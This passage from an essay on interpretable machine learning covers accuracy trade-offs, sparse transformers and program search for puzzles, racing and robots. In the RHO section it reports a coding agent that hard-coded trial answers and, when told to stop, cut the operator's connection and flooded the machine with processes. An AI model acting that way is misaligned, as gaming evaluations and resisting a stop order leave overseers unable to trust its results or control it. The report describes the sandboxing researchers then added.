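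The theorem supports only part of this. A short learner whose only input is the sequence remains a short program by Legg's measure, however much it writes to its memory or changes its own code, so the limit still applies to it. A trained language model can be much more complex than its training code because it also contains information from its training text. This fits the explanation from Byrnes, and from Lillicrap and Kording, that the complexity comes from the world.

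When a commenter cited Legg's theorem against Ruthenis's plan for a readable world-model, Ruthenis replied that something complex can still be structured. Wikipedia is too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can use it because they can find the article they need and ignore the rest. Ruthenis expects knowledge of the world to divide into modules in the same way. This is a good answer to the theorem, because Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of the shortest description, so an encyclopedia and a tangled mess can be equally complex.

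Wyeth's separate argument about compression is harder for Ruthenis to answer. A maximally compressed object looks like noise, because any remaining pattern could be used to compress it further. Wikipedia isn't compressed in this way, since its articles repeat background from other articles and its sentences use more letters than they need. A compressed copy contains the same facts in much less space, but nobody can read it without unpacking it first.

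Ruthenis wants the shortest description, which would leave out this kind of repetition. In the earlier example of ten shops, the short version stores only 5 bits for each shop, so a reader can't reconstruct a shop's report without looking up the 20 bits that all the shops share. Readers of a full world-model would have to follow many such references unless its designers accepted a longer version that repeats some information.

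## How much accuracy a restricted class costs

If knowledge of the world is as irregular as Byrnes, Lillicrap and Kording think, a class of readable functions will miss some of it and predict less accurately. But a narrower class is also less likely to overfit a small dataset, so restricting the class can raise or lower accuracy. The measured drop in accuracy is very different for tabular data and for language.

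### Two kinds of error

A learned function can do worse than the best possible function for two reasons. The class may contain no function that good, which causes approximation error. The learner may also miss the best function in the class because a limited dataset doesn't show which one it is, which causes estimation error. The two add up:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error

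Suppose a company wants to predict how long deliveries take in a city with ten equally busy districts. In five districts the average is 3 minutes above the city's average, and in the other five it is 3 minutes below. Delivery times within each district vary randomly around its average, with a variance of 100. The narrow class allows one prediction for the whole city, while the wide class allows a separate prediction for each district. The loss is squared error, so the best fit sets each prediction to the average of the training deliveries it covers.

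The best single prediction is 3 minutes off in every district, so the narrow class has an approximation error of 3² = 9. The wide class has no approximation error. An average of k deliveries has an expected squared error of 100/k. If n deliveries are spread evenly over the city, the narrow class's single prediction is the average of all n, so its estimation error is 100/n. Each prediction in the wide class is the average of only n/10 deliveries, so its estimation error is 1,000/n.

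| Training deliveries | Excess error with one prediction | Excess error with ten predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 50 |
| 50 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 20 |
| 100 | 9 + 1 = 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9 + 0.1 = 9.1 | 1 |

With fewer than 100 deliveries, the narrow class is more accurate than the wide one, even though it can't be exactly right about any district. Beyond that, the wide class is more accurate, and more data barely improve the narrow one.

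### When interpretability costs accuracy

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel Roy apply this split to interpretability in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They leave the term undefined and assume only that someone has judged each function in a class F to be interpretable or not, without looking at the training data. The learner then picks the function with the lowest training error from the interpretable part of F instead of from all of it.

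Restricting the search from F to its interpretable functions can never reduce the approximation error, because those functions were already available in F. But it often reduces the estimation error, so accuracy falls only if the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls. If it rises by less, the interpretable model is more accurate. Both outcomes are possible, so studies that find a trade-off don't contradict Rudin's examples of interpretable models that lose no accuracy.

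Restricting a class can reduce estimation error, by an amount that depends on how much data there is relative to the size of the class. One measure of size is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class can fit perfectly whatever their labels. In the exclusive-or example, the VC dimension is 2 for one-question trees, 3 for linear threshold rules and 4 for two-level trees. When the number of examples is much larger than the VC dimension of F, the estimation error is already small, so any rise in approximation error makes predictions worse. With less data, the restriction may reduce estimation error by at least as much as it raises approximation error.

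The wide class can have the smaller bound on estimation error, despite its greater capacity. The bound usually shrinks in proportion to √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class and m is the number of examples, but it can shrink much faster, in proportion to C/m, if the class contains a nearly perfect function. Suppose F has a capacity of 100 and contains a perfect function, while its interpretable part has a capacity of 25 and doesn't. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.01 for F and 0.05 for the interpretable part. Narrowing the class then raises both the lowest error that any function in it can achieve and the bound on estimation error.

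All this assumes that the learner can find the function with the lowest training error. Dziugaite and colleagues give a case where it can't always do so quickly. The readable class consists of formulas of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions joined by "and". Even when such a formula fits the data perfectly, no fast method can always find one unless a standard conjecture about computation is false. The same function can be written as a long list of three-way "or" conditions joined by "and", and a fast method can learn that form. With 20 features, the list can have up to 64,000 conditions, so it may be hard to read, and guaranteeing its accuracy requires more data.

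*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) draws on this framework to describe the "price of interpretability" as the accuracy lost when none of the accurate models is interpretable. This loss has to be measured separately for each kind of task.

### Tables of data

The readable models with the best recent measurements are additive. A generalised additive model predicts with a sum of curves, one for each feature:

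prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A reader can plot each curve in an additive model and see, for instance, how risk changes with age. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a modern additive model that can also include terms for pairs of features. A pair term can represent the exclusive-or of two features, but not an interaction among three. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models perform worse on datasets dominated by such higher-order interactions.

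Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, removing duplicates, artificial data and tasks that nobody would solve with a table. TabArena rates methods on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means one method should beat the other on about 91% of datasets.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the ratings as of late October 2026. After each method is tuned and several versions of it are averaged, EBM is rated 1,254. LightGBM, which adds up many trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, is rated 1,411, and the neural network RealMLP 1,476. LightGBM should therefore beat EBM on about 71% of datasets, or 66% of those where the task is to predict a category and 89% of those where it is to predict a number.

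Elo counts wins but ignores their margins, which vary enormously. The table gives Erickson and colleagues' results for seven of the datasets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better. The other measure is the typical size of the error, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Measure | EBM | LightGBM | RealMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
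| Diabetes | AUC | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Customer churn | AUC | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.927 |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Airline satisfaction | AUC | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Concrete strength | Error | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.13 |
| Diamond prices | Error | 612 | 519 | 514 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | Error | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.11 |

On the first three datasets, the additive model loses no noticeable accuracy. On airline satisfaction, it ranks pairs wrongly almost three times as often as LightGBM (1.4% against 0.5%), and on aerofoil noise, its error is 75% higher than RealMLP's. This fits the link between noisy data and simple models performing well. Credit card default depends on much that the table doesn't contain, whereas the aerofoil data come from controlled wind-tunnel tests in which a few physical quantities interact.

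Dataset size also matters, as the theory predicts. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons and found that neither method consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, though their advantage narrowed over time. Additive models were most competitive on small datasets.

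There is less evidence about single trees and rule lists, which are even more restricted. None of the 16 methods that TabArena started with is a sparse tree or a rule list. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites an older study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 drug-research tasks. On average, the main readable method trailed the best ensemble by less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. The AUC limit is loose, since 0.1 is about ten times the gap on airline satisfaction. The re-arrest rule list matched random forests, but on the kind of noisy data where a small model should do well.

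Tabular foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest competitor. They train in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, they use its labelled rows as context to predict the labels of the other rows, without further training. Kumo-Tabular, rated 1,957, should beat EBM on about 98% of datasets. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) places a newer version of another such model, LimiX-2, slightly ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

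Much of that lead comes from training rather than from the restriction to readable models. Foundation models are pretrained on other tables, which reduces estimation error, while EBM is trained from scratch on each dataset. Cheng and colleagues improved only the artificial tables used in training and gained 228 points on tasks with numerical answers. Nobody knows how well an additive model with similar pretraining would do, and a hospital that chooses EBM still gives up the whole lead.

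### Language

Text has no columns with fixed meanings, so a restricted language model must form its own concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make those concepts easier to find by training transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron can interact with only a few other parts of the network.

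In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, the method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It starts with a full network and gradually keeps fewer weights. This restriction applies to all weights, including those that represent the input words. A milder restriction allows only about a quarter of the units to be active at a time.

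To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could reach a loss of 0.15 with all other units frozen at their average activity. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They counted the connections in each circuit and took the geometric mean over the tasks. By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted Python equally well.

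The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records its type, and a later layer copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction is better evidence that the researchers understand the circuit than a small number of connections is.

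At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider network has more places to put those weights, so the class of functions grows even though each function has the same number of nonzero weights as before.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because training searches imperfectly, leaving many neurons permanently inactive, and partly because current hardware handles scattered zeros inefficiently. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They hope instead to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for the same circuits in stronger models.

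A year later, the main limit is still that interpretability is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The model's neurons track grammar and the states of characters, but it is too small to represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

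Researchers have made more progress on reading the weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike in dense models.

Sparsity itself doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) trained language models repeatedly on a limited amount of text. At the best level of sparsity, the sparse models matched dense models with about 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations. This agrees with the delivery example, where a narrower class does best when data are scarce. But the aim was efficiency, so the result doesn't show that anyone could interpret those models.

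A much lighter restriction loses far less accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes models from the company Guide Labs that pass their internal state through a layer of named concepts just before the output. The team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts for this purpose. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and an unnamed remainder. Their model Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

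A user can see that a concept raised the probability of a word, and can reduce that concept's influence. As in ProtoPNet, however, the restriction covers only the end of the network, and an ordinary transformer still computes how strongly each concept applies.

### Ruthenis's dial

Ruthenis sees a general tradeoff in such results. Ruthenis argues that deep learning works because training is free to find whatever internal concepts suit the data, and that this freedom is also why people can't read the result. A designer can push towards readability by rewarding sparsity, or by searching over programs that may call small neural networks, and can choose how strongly to push, as with λ in the general objective. A weak push leaves the model about as messy as before, while a strong one severely limits what it can do. Ruthenis cites the sparse transformers as an example of the second problem.

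One of the researchers behind those transformers replied that the factor of 100 to 1,000 is too pessimistic, because the team had focused on getting the method to work at all. The researcher expects further work could narrow the gap a lot, but probably not close it. Ruthenis also accepts that a middle setting might make a model usefully clearer without severely weakening it.

A mild restriction may change a model's computation more than Ruthenis suggests. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from a trained model and makes only its attention sparse, aiming to keep its performance. On two tasks, the most important attention heads in the sparse version of GPT-2 overlapped with the original ones by only 40–50%, so the restriction reorganised the computation considerably.

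Ruthenis also gives the main argument that the trade-off between readability and capability is avoidable. On this argument, a restriction hurts only if it keeps training from finding the real structure of the problem. If researchers discover part of that structure and build it in, the model can become both more readable and more capable.

In the delivery example, suppose the five slow districts all lie south of a river. A class with one prediction for each side of the river has no approximation error and an estimation error of 200/n. With 100 deliveries, its excess error is 2, compared with 10 for both the single prediction and the ten separate ones. If the company instead splits the city into east and west, and three of the five eastern districts are slow, the approximation error is 8.64 and the excess error is 10.64. Both classes allow two predictions, but only the river split separates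 the slow districts from the rest.

Restricting an image network to apply the same detector at every position helps, because a dog's position in a photograph doesn't change what it is. But the flower recogniser, which divided flowers as people do, lost 16 points of accuracy. It is hard to know the right structure in advance, and nobody has a description of language complete enough to build into a model.

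### Working with gradient descent

The interpretability company Goodfire proposes influencing what a network learns without restricting it to a readable form. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (Goodfire, 2026) advises developers not to fight gradient descent. If the data require a concept, blocking the direction in which the network would normally represent it will eventually fail, because the network will learn to represent it another way.

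In Goodfire's example, a network trained on text that solves arithmetic problems in the style of a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split each training update into parts with labels such as "pirate speech". Just deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the network learns the style in another way. Goodfire says other algorithms can select the arithmetic and leave out the style, and that its own methods so far handle relatively simple behaviours.

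Goodfire rejects writing networks by hand or building in human rules of thumb, citing Sutton's bitter lesson. It places its approach between accepting any function that fits the data and writing the program oneself. This avoids much of the accuracy loss from restricting the class of functions, but the result is still an ordinary network, which people can understand only as well as their tools allow.

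Weight sparsity differs from deleting the pirate direction because training can't restore a connection that the method keeps at zero. But training can still make the remaining connections do several jobs. Gao and colleagues found signs of this in their more complex circuits, where concepts were often spread over several units that also did other work. Goodfire's warning therefore also applies to hard restrictions if they block something needed to fit the data.

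### A measurement that would decide

Researchers could test these claims by training pairs of models that differ only in the restriction, at several levels of computing power. Madsen and colleagues did this for their concept layer over a thousandfold range. They found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that was constant at every scale, while their measures of interpretability improved. Testing restrictions on the whole network in the same way would be more informative. If the dial argument is right, every restriction strong enough to make such a network readable will greatly reduce its performance at every scale. A single restriction that made the network both clearer and more accurate than its unrestricted counterpart would refute the argument.

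Readability should be measured separately from the restriction itself. For sparse networks, a count of connections partly repeats the restriction, so a better test is whether people who have studied a model can predict its mistakes on new inputs, as Gao and colleagues tested with long lists. Goodfire's method could be included in the same comparison, with the same data and computing budget.

Varying the amount of data would help explain any gap in accuracy. If a restricted model does relatively well on small datasets and falls behind on large ones, as in the delivery example, the class is probably too narrow. But a gap that persists with plenty of data could also come from a poor search. If another method found a model in the same class that closed the gap, that would show the search had caused it.

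## Whether programs can be found by direct search

A search can miss a good program because there are too many programs to try. Suppose a language has 10 building blocks and a program is a sequence of them. There are 10¹² sequences of length 12, and a computer that tests a million per second needs about 12 days to try them all. At length 15 there are 10¹⁵ sequences, which take about 32 years. With 20 building blocks instead of 10, the sequences of length 12 take about 130 years.

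A search is much faster if it can check parts of a program separately. Checking each third of a 12-step program on its own would need at most 3 × 10⁴ = 30,000 tries, which take 0.03 seconds. Exact tree search gets a similar benefit by proving that no completion of a partial tree can beat the best tree found so far. Ruling out partial programs is harder in general, because a later step can undo an earlier mistake, whereas the errors in a fixed leaf of a tree are permanent.

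Another option is to search a smaller set of programs. *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* (Fitzgerald, 2020) describes a search limited to programs that have no loops and use every component in a small library exactly once. If the library has one component that takes a single value and one that takes two, only six programs with one input are possible. One test problem is to mark the rightmost 0 in a string of bits, so that 011010011 becomes 000000100. A program can do this in three steps by flipping every bit, adding 1 to the original, and keeping the bits that are 1 in both results. The search found a solution to this problem in under a second and the shortest one in about a minute, but on some harder problems it found nothing before Fitzgerald stopped waiting.

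Larger programs need a search that learns from its failures. Researchers have guided such searches with evolution, a trained neural network or a language model.

### Evolving a formula

Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data, often uses evolution. The search starts with random short formulas and measures the error and length of each. It then copies one of the better formulas and mutates it by changing a random piece, or swaps pieces between two formulas. If the formula contains constants, an ordinary numerical method adjusts them to fit the data. The search then selects which formulas to keep and repeats the cycle.

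Suppose the measurements at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2.1, 5.9, 12.1 and 19.9, and the search has tried these formulas:

| Formula | Symbols, without brackets | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 45.41 |
| x × x | 3 | 7.41 |
| 4.33 × x | 3 | 5.01 |
| x × (x + 1) | 5 | 0.01 |
| Cubic with four fitted constants | 13 | 0 |

The search can drop x × x, because 4.33 × x is just as short and more accurate. Each of the other four formulas has a lower error than every shorter formula in the table. They form the frontier between error and size, and selection keeps all of them. A single mutation, replacing 4.33 with (x + 1), turns the third formula into the fourth and reduces the error from 5.01 to 0.01.

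The cubic fits perfectly only because it also fits the noise in the measurements. At x = 5 it predicts 28.5, while x × (x + 1) gives 30. If the shorter formula is true, the cubic is wrong by 1.5, although the measurements were wrong by only 0.1. Keeping the whole frontier lets a person see where extra length stops improving the fit enough to be worthwhile, without choosing the penalty λ in advance. In this example, any λ between 0.00125 and 2.5 selects x × (x + 1), so the choice would be easy.

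Evolution works well here because a small change to a formula often gives a slightly better formula. If no small change improves the result, as with exclusive-or and the greedy tree, selection cannot guide the search.

### AlexNot

Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested how much evolutionary search can do without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark devised by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle gives two to six examples of coloured grids before and after a hidden rule changes them, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so a designer can't write the rules in advance, and the examples are too few to train an ordinary neural network. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as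 movement, counting, and same or different. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

AlexNot evolves programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids, favouring those that compress the examples best. As with Ruthenis's two-part descriptions, a good program must be short and accurate. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search. For instance, if the same shapes appeared in both grids but in different places, a matcher could steer the search towards programs that move things. AlexNot returns a range of plausible programs, all of which people can read.

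AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. ARC Prize, which runs an annual contest on the benchmark, lists 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% as the top three scores of 2025, at $0.20 per puzzle. AlexNot did about as well as the third-placed system for less than a five-thousandth of the cost, but the comparison favours AlexNot because developers can study the public puzzles while they write pattern-matchers, whereas the contest uses hidden ones.

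Scores rose enormously in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

| System | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public evaluation | 13.33% |
| NVARC, the 2025 winner, a neural system | Private | 24.0% |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | Contest leaderboard | 31.53% |
| Model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch | Contest leaderboard | 35.69% |
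| Frieder's coding agents | Contest leaderboard | 87.22% |
| Chen's system, the 2026 winner | Private | 91.25% |

AlexNot alone is now far behind, but the score for its combination with NVARC suggests that it solves some puzzles the neural system misses. However, the scores for NVARC alone and for the combination may come from different sets of puzzles.

That isn't evidence against searching for programs, because one of the strongest systems does so. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes separate agents that write and test programs for each puzzle. The agents use a language model with 176 billion parameters. Another stage then inspects their solutions and can revise the output grids, so the final answer may not be what any program produced. The system ran on four graphics processors for twelve hours, or about 12 processor-minutes for each of the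 contest's 240 hidden puzzles.

Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept, and don't want the field to return to AI without neural networks. They also built a version that searches for differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. It recovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse and noisy measurements. Recovering a known equation is easier than finding a new one, because the designers know which operations the answer needs.

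### Learning to race from a neural teacher

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for its behaviour instead of from examples with right answers. The resulting policy, the function that chooses its actions, is usually a neural network. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) searched for a policy in the form of a short program. The main test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the policy reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration.

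The designer first writes a sketch, a grammar that restricts the form of the program. The sketch for TORCS allows conditions on sensor readings, and each branch must end in a PID controller, which holds a quantity near a target. The controller's output depends on the current gap, the sum of recent gaps and the latest change. The sketch does not specify which conditions to test or which constants to use.

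Reward alone is a poor guide to these choices, because it adds up a long drive and can change erratically when the program changes a little. Verma and colleagues therefore used a trained network as a teacher, or oracle, which can say what it would do in any situation. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a neural network to drive by ordinary reinforcement learning, let it complete a lap, and record each situation and the network's action.
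2. List programs that fit the sketch, with shorter ones first, and adjust their constants to imitate those actions. Drive with the closest imitations and start from the one that earns the most reward.
3. Let the current program drive, and ask the network what it would have done in each situation the program met. Add these answers to the record.
4. Look at programs similar to the current one, and switch to the one whose actions are closest to the network's over the whole record.
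5. Repeat the last two steps until the reward stops improving.

Querying the network again in step 3 matters because an imperfect imitation soon leaves the network's path. The network never steers towards a wall, so a recording of its own lap doesn't show how to recover from steering towards one.

One resulting program controls acceleration with two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and position on the track:

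acceleration = 3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed)

The target engine speed is 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. If the car is on the line and engine speed has been steady at 0.40, the formula gives about 0.16. If engine speed has just risen from 0.39 to 0.40, the last term subtracts 0.49 and the result is about −0.33. A reader can therefore see that the program eases off when engine speed rises quickly. Verma and colleagues also proved limits on how sharply the program's acceleration can change while engine speed is nearly steady, but verification tools of the time couldn't handle the network.

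The program was slower than the network that served as its teacher. It took 61.6 seconds to lap the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, compared with 54.3 for the network, and 2 minutes 39 seconds to lap the harder track, Aalborg, compared with 1 minute 50. But it steered more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors it relies on failed half the time, it drove 1,976 metres of the easier track before crashing, while the network drove only 21.

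Without the sketch, the search found no program within twelve hours that could finish a lap of either track. Without the network, it found one that finished a lap of the easier track in just over two minutes, but none that could finish a lap of the harder track. The network was therefore necessary to find a good program, even though the finished program doesn't contain it.

But the designers supplied most of the structure. When Verma and colleagues banned conditions, leaving a single PID controller, lap times hardly changed on the easier track and rose by about six seconds on the harder one. The search mainly had to find good constants for a kind of controller that engineers already knew would work. The inputs were also meaningful numbers, such as engine speed, rather than images, which Verma and colleagues left for later work.

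### Why the programs coped with new tracks

In the 2018 results, the programs could finish four tracks they hadn't trained on, while the networks crashed on all four. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. Another plausible explanation is that a short program has less room to memorise one track.

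To test this, they halved the reward for speed along the track and trained new networks. The table gives average lap times and the share of these cautious networks that finished each new track.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
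| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (all) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (all) |

Most cautious networks coped with the new tracks, so a network can generalise here too. The percentages leave out networks that never learned their training track. Only 13 of 30 learned CG-Speedway-1, and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg.

Rajabpour and colleagues found something similar in Karel, a simulated grid where a robot moves around and picks up markers. Earlier networks that took the whole grid as input had failed when it grew to 100 by 100 squares. Rajabpour and colleagues gave their networks only the few facts available to the programs, plus the network's own previous action. These networks solved four of the five tasks perfectly on the large grid, while the programs solved two. Neither did well on the remaining task.

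This weakens the case that programs generalise better because they are programs. In both tests, part of their advantage came from behaving cautiously or ignoring distracting inputs, and a network can do either. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better on some tasks, such as those that need a stack (a store in which the last item in is the first out), and argue that researchers should test programs on such tasks.

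### Language models as proposers

A language model can replace random mutation. It was trained on a great deal of code, so it proposes far fewer useless programs. Given the current program and a report of what went wrong, the model proposes a new version, which an evaluator runs and scores. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use this loop to look for mathematical constructions and other scientific results.

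Jeremy Berman's early system for ARC puzzles wrote at most 500 Python functions per puzzle. His 2025 follow-up, *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, kept the evolutionary method but replaced the Python functions with instructions in plain English. It scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a record at the time. English can express rules that are awkward to write as code, and people can read them, but only a language model, which is itself a neural network, can carry them out. Frieder's much higher score with programs shows that code wasn't a lasting obstacle, though language models had also improved a lot by then.

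*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to robots. Its method, Robotics Harness Optimization, evolves a policy written as a repository, a set of code files that work together. One file might choose the routine for a task, while others might locate objects, plan a grasp or move the arm. Fixing a failure to pick up a cube can require changing several files at once, which a method that edits one function at a time can't easily do.

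Each round starts with a repository from an earlier round and a report of how it did on a small batch of tasks. A coding agent reads the report, edits the files, writes tests and tries the result in a simulated robot environment, taking up to 150 turns. The evaluator then runs the new repository on the same batch. If the new repository earns a higher total reward than the original, the evaluator tests it on all the validation tasks.

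The search keeps a frontier here too, but it compares candidates by task instead of by length. A repository that is best at stacking cubes can survive even if it fails at everything else, until another does at least as well at stacking. Later rounds can then build on it. In the main run, the search kept 87 repositories, pruned 79 and rejected 77 other attempts. Only a few branches kept improving, and the final repository came from one of them. At the end, RHO deploys the frontier repository with the highest average reward.

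On seven Robosuite tasks, in which simulated robot arms handle objects, RHO's final program succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70.0%). The best earlier system, CaP-Agent0, succeeded in 478, but it called a language model up to 66 times per trial to rewrite its code, which RHO's program does not need to do while running. When CaP-Agent0 had to write its code in one go, its success rate fell to 24%. RHO's search used 70 of the 700 trials, and the program succeeded in 49 of those, also 70%, so there is no sign that it had memorised them.

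The program's success varied a lot by task. It wiped up the spill in all 100 trials, passed an object between two arms in 86, and fitted a nut in only one. CaP-Agent0 was clearly better than the program at restacking cubes (89 against 54) and at lifting with two arms (74 against 53).

Elmaaroufi and colleagues also used LIBERO-PRO, a test that moves objects or changes the instructions for familiar tasks. RHO's program succeeded in 45.0% of trials, compared with 12.8% for π₀.₅ and none for OpenVLA, two neural networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements. All the tests took place in simulation, but the researchers expect such programs to work on real robots after people adapt the vision systems and retune some constants.

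The repeated search was expensive but made a large difference. A single session with the coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.5, cost $3.19 and produced a program that succeeded in 30% of the Robosuite trials. The full search of 200 rounds cost $2,821.

Elmaaroufi and colleagues also tried restricting the form of the code. With the smaller model Qwen3.6-27B, free-form code reached 35.0%. Programs written as finite-state machines, which are always in one of several named modes and follow fixed rules for switching between them, are easier to check but reached only 18.1%. The lower score could come from a weaker search instead of the restriction itself, because the agent called the simulator only 62 times in the restricted run, compared with 209 times in the free-form run.

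### Neural networks inside the code

RHO's final programs are readable, but they call neural networks. According to *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026), which evolves robot programs in a similar way, RHO relies on SAM and Molmo to locate objects. SAM is a version of the network that Segerie and Gédéon used to divide images, and Molmo can point to objects described in words. A person can read what RHO's code does with a cube's position but can't tell from the code why a network gave that position.

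The code contains some protection against the networks' mistakes. The best program rejects objects of an implausible size. When SAM's confidence falls below a threshold, the program uses Molmo instead and tries several cameras. Before grasping an object, it checks that the arm can reach both the object and the position to which the object will be lifted. The search found these checks, and anyone can read, test or change them. They catch only errors that look implausible, though, so a confident mistake about a cube of normal size can pass.

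A program could avoid neural vision by reading exact positions from the simulator, as programs do in another project, EmbodiedSWE. A real robot can't do this, so it must find the cube in an image, which is much like finding Segerie and Gédéon's petal.

Some systems leave even more to a network. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes a robot whose tools are tested pieces of code, but a large pretrained model chooses which tool to use at every step. RHO can also improve such systems. On one benchmark, it raised success on the harder tasks from 23.5% to 44.3% by rewriting the prompts and tools around a language model that stays in control. In both cases, people can read the tools but not the process that chooses between them.

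### Whether it matters who wrote the program

When a language model proposes a program, the model's opacity does not affect how the finished code runs. Whether that opacity still matters depends on how well people can check the code. Anyone can verify the tree for exclusive-or on four inputs, whoever proposed it. A solver can likewise check each program from Fitzgerald's method against an exact specification.

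RHO evaluates programs only by their scores in simulated trials, so a program that does well in those trials and badly elsewhere gets the same score as one that does well everywhere. Random mutation can produce the first kind of program only by accident, but a capable coding agent can work out how the evaluator operates and write code to exploit it.

In early runs of RHO, an agent hard-coded the answers to particular trials instead of solving the tasks. When told to stop, it cut the operator's connection to the computer and overloaded the machine by starting processes without limit. Elmaaroufi and colleagues concluded that instructions are not enough to control such an agent. They moved the evaluator to where the agent couldn't access it, allowed only approved calls to the simulator, and rejected any repository that changed protected files.

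These measures protect the score, but they don't show what else the code might do. Someone has to read the code to find that out, as Segerie and Gédéon's reviewers would. RHO accepts changes that earn more reward, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the repository is short or clear. Elmaaroufi and colleagues suggest adding the repository's size to the objective in future work.

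## Whether a trained network can be turned into a program

Searching directly for programs is slow because programs are discrete, so the search has no gradient to follow. A compromise is to train a neural network with gradient descent but still end up with a program. Some researchers restrict the network from the start so that it becomes a program when training ends. Others train an ordinary network and translate it into a program afterwards.

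### Making a choice continuous

Relaxation replaces a choice between options with a mixture of them. Suppose one step of a program must either keep two numbers in order or swap them. The relaxed step uses the matrix with rows (p, 1 − p) and (1 − p, p), where p lies between 0 and 1. It turns the pair (a, b) into

(pa + (1 − p)b, (1 − p)a + pb)

The step outputs (a, b) when p = 1, keeping the order, and (b, a) when p = 0, swapping it. Between these values, a small change in p changes the output slightly, so gradient descent can adjust p.

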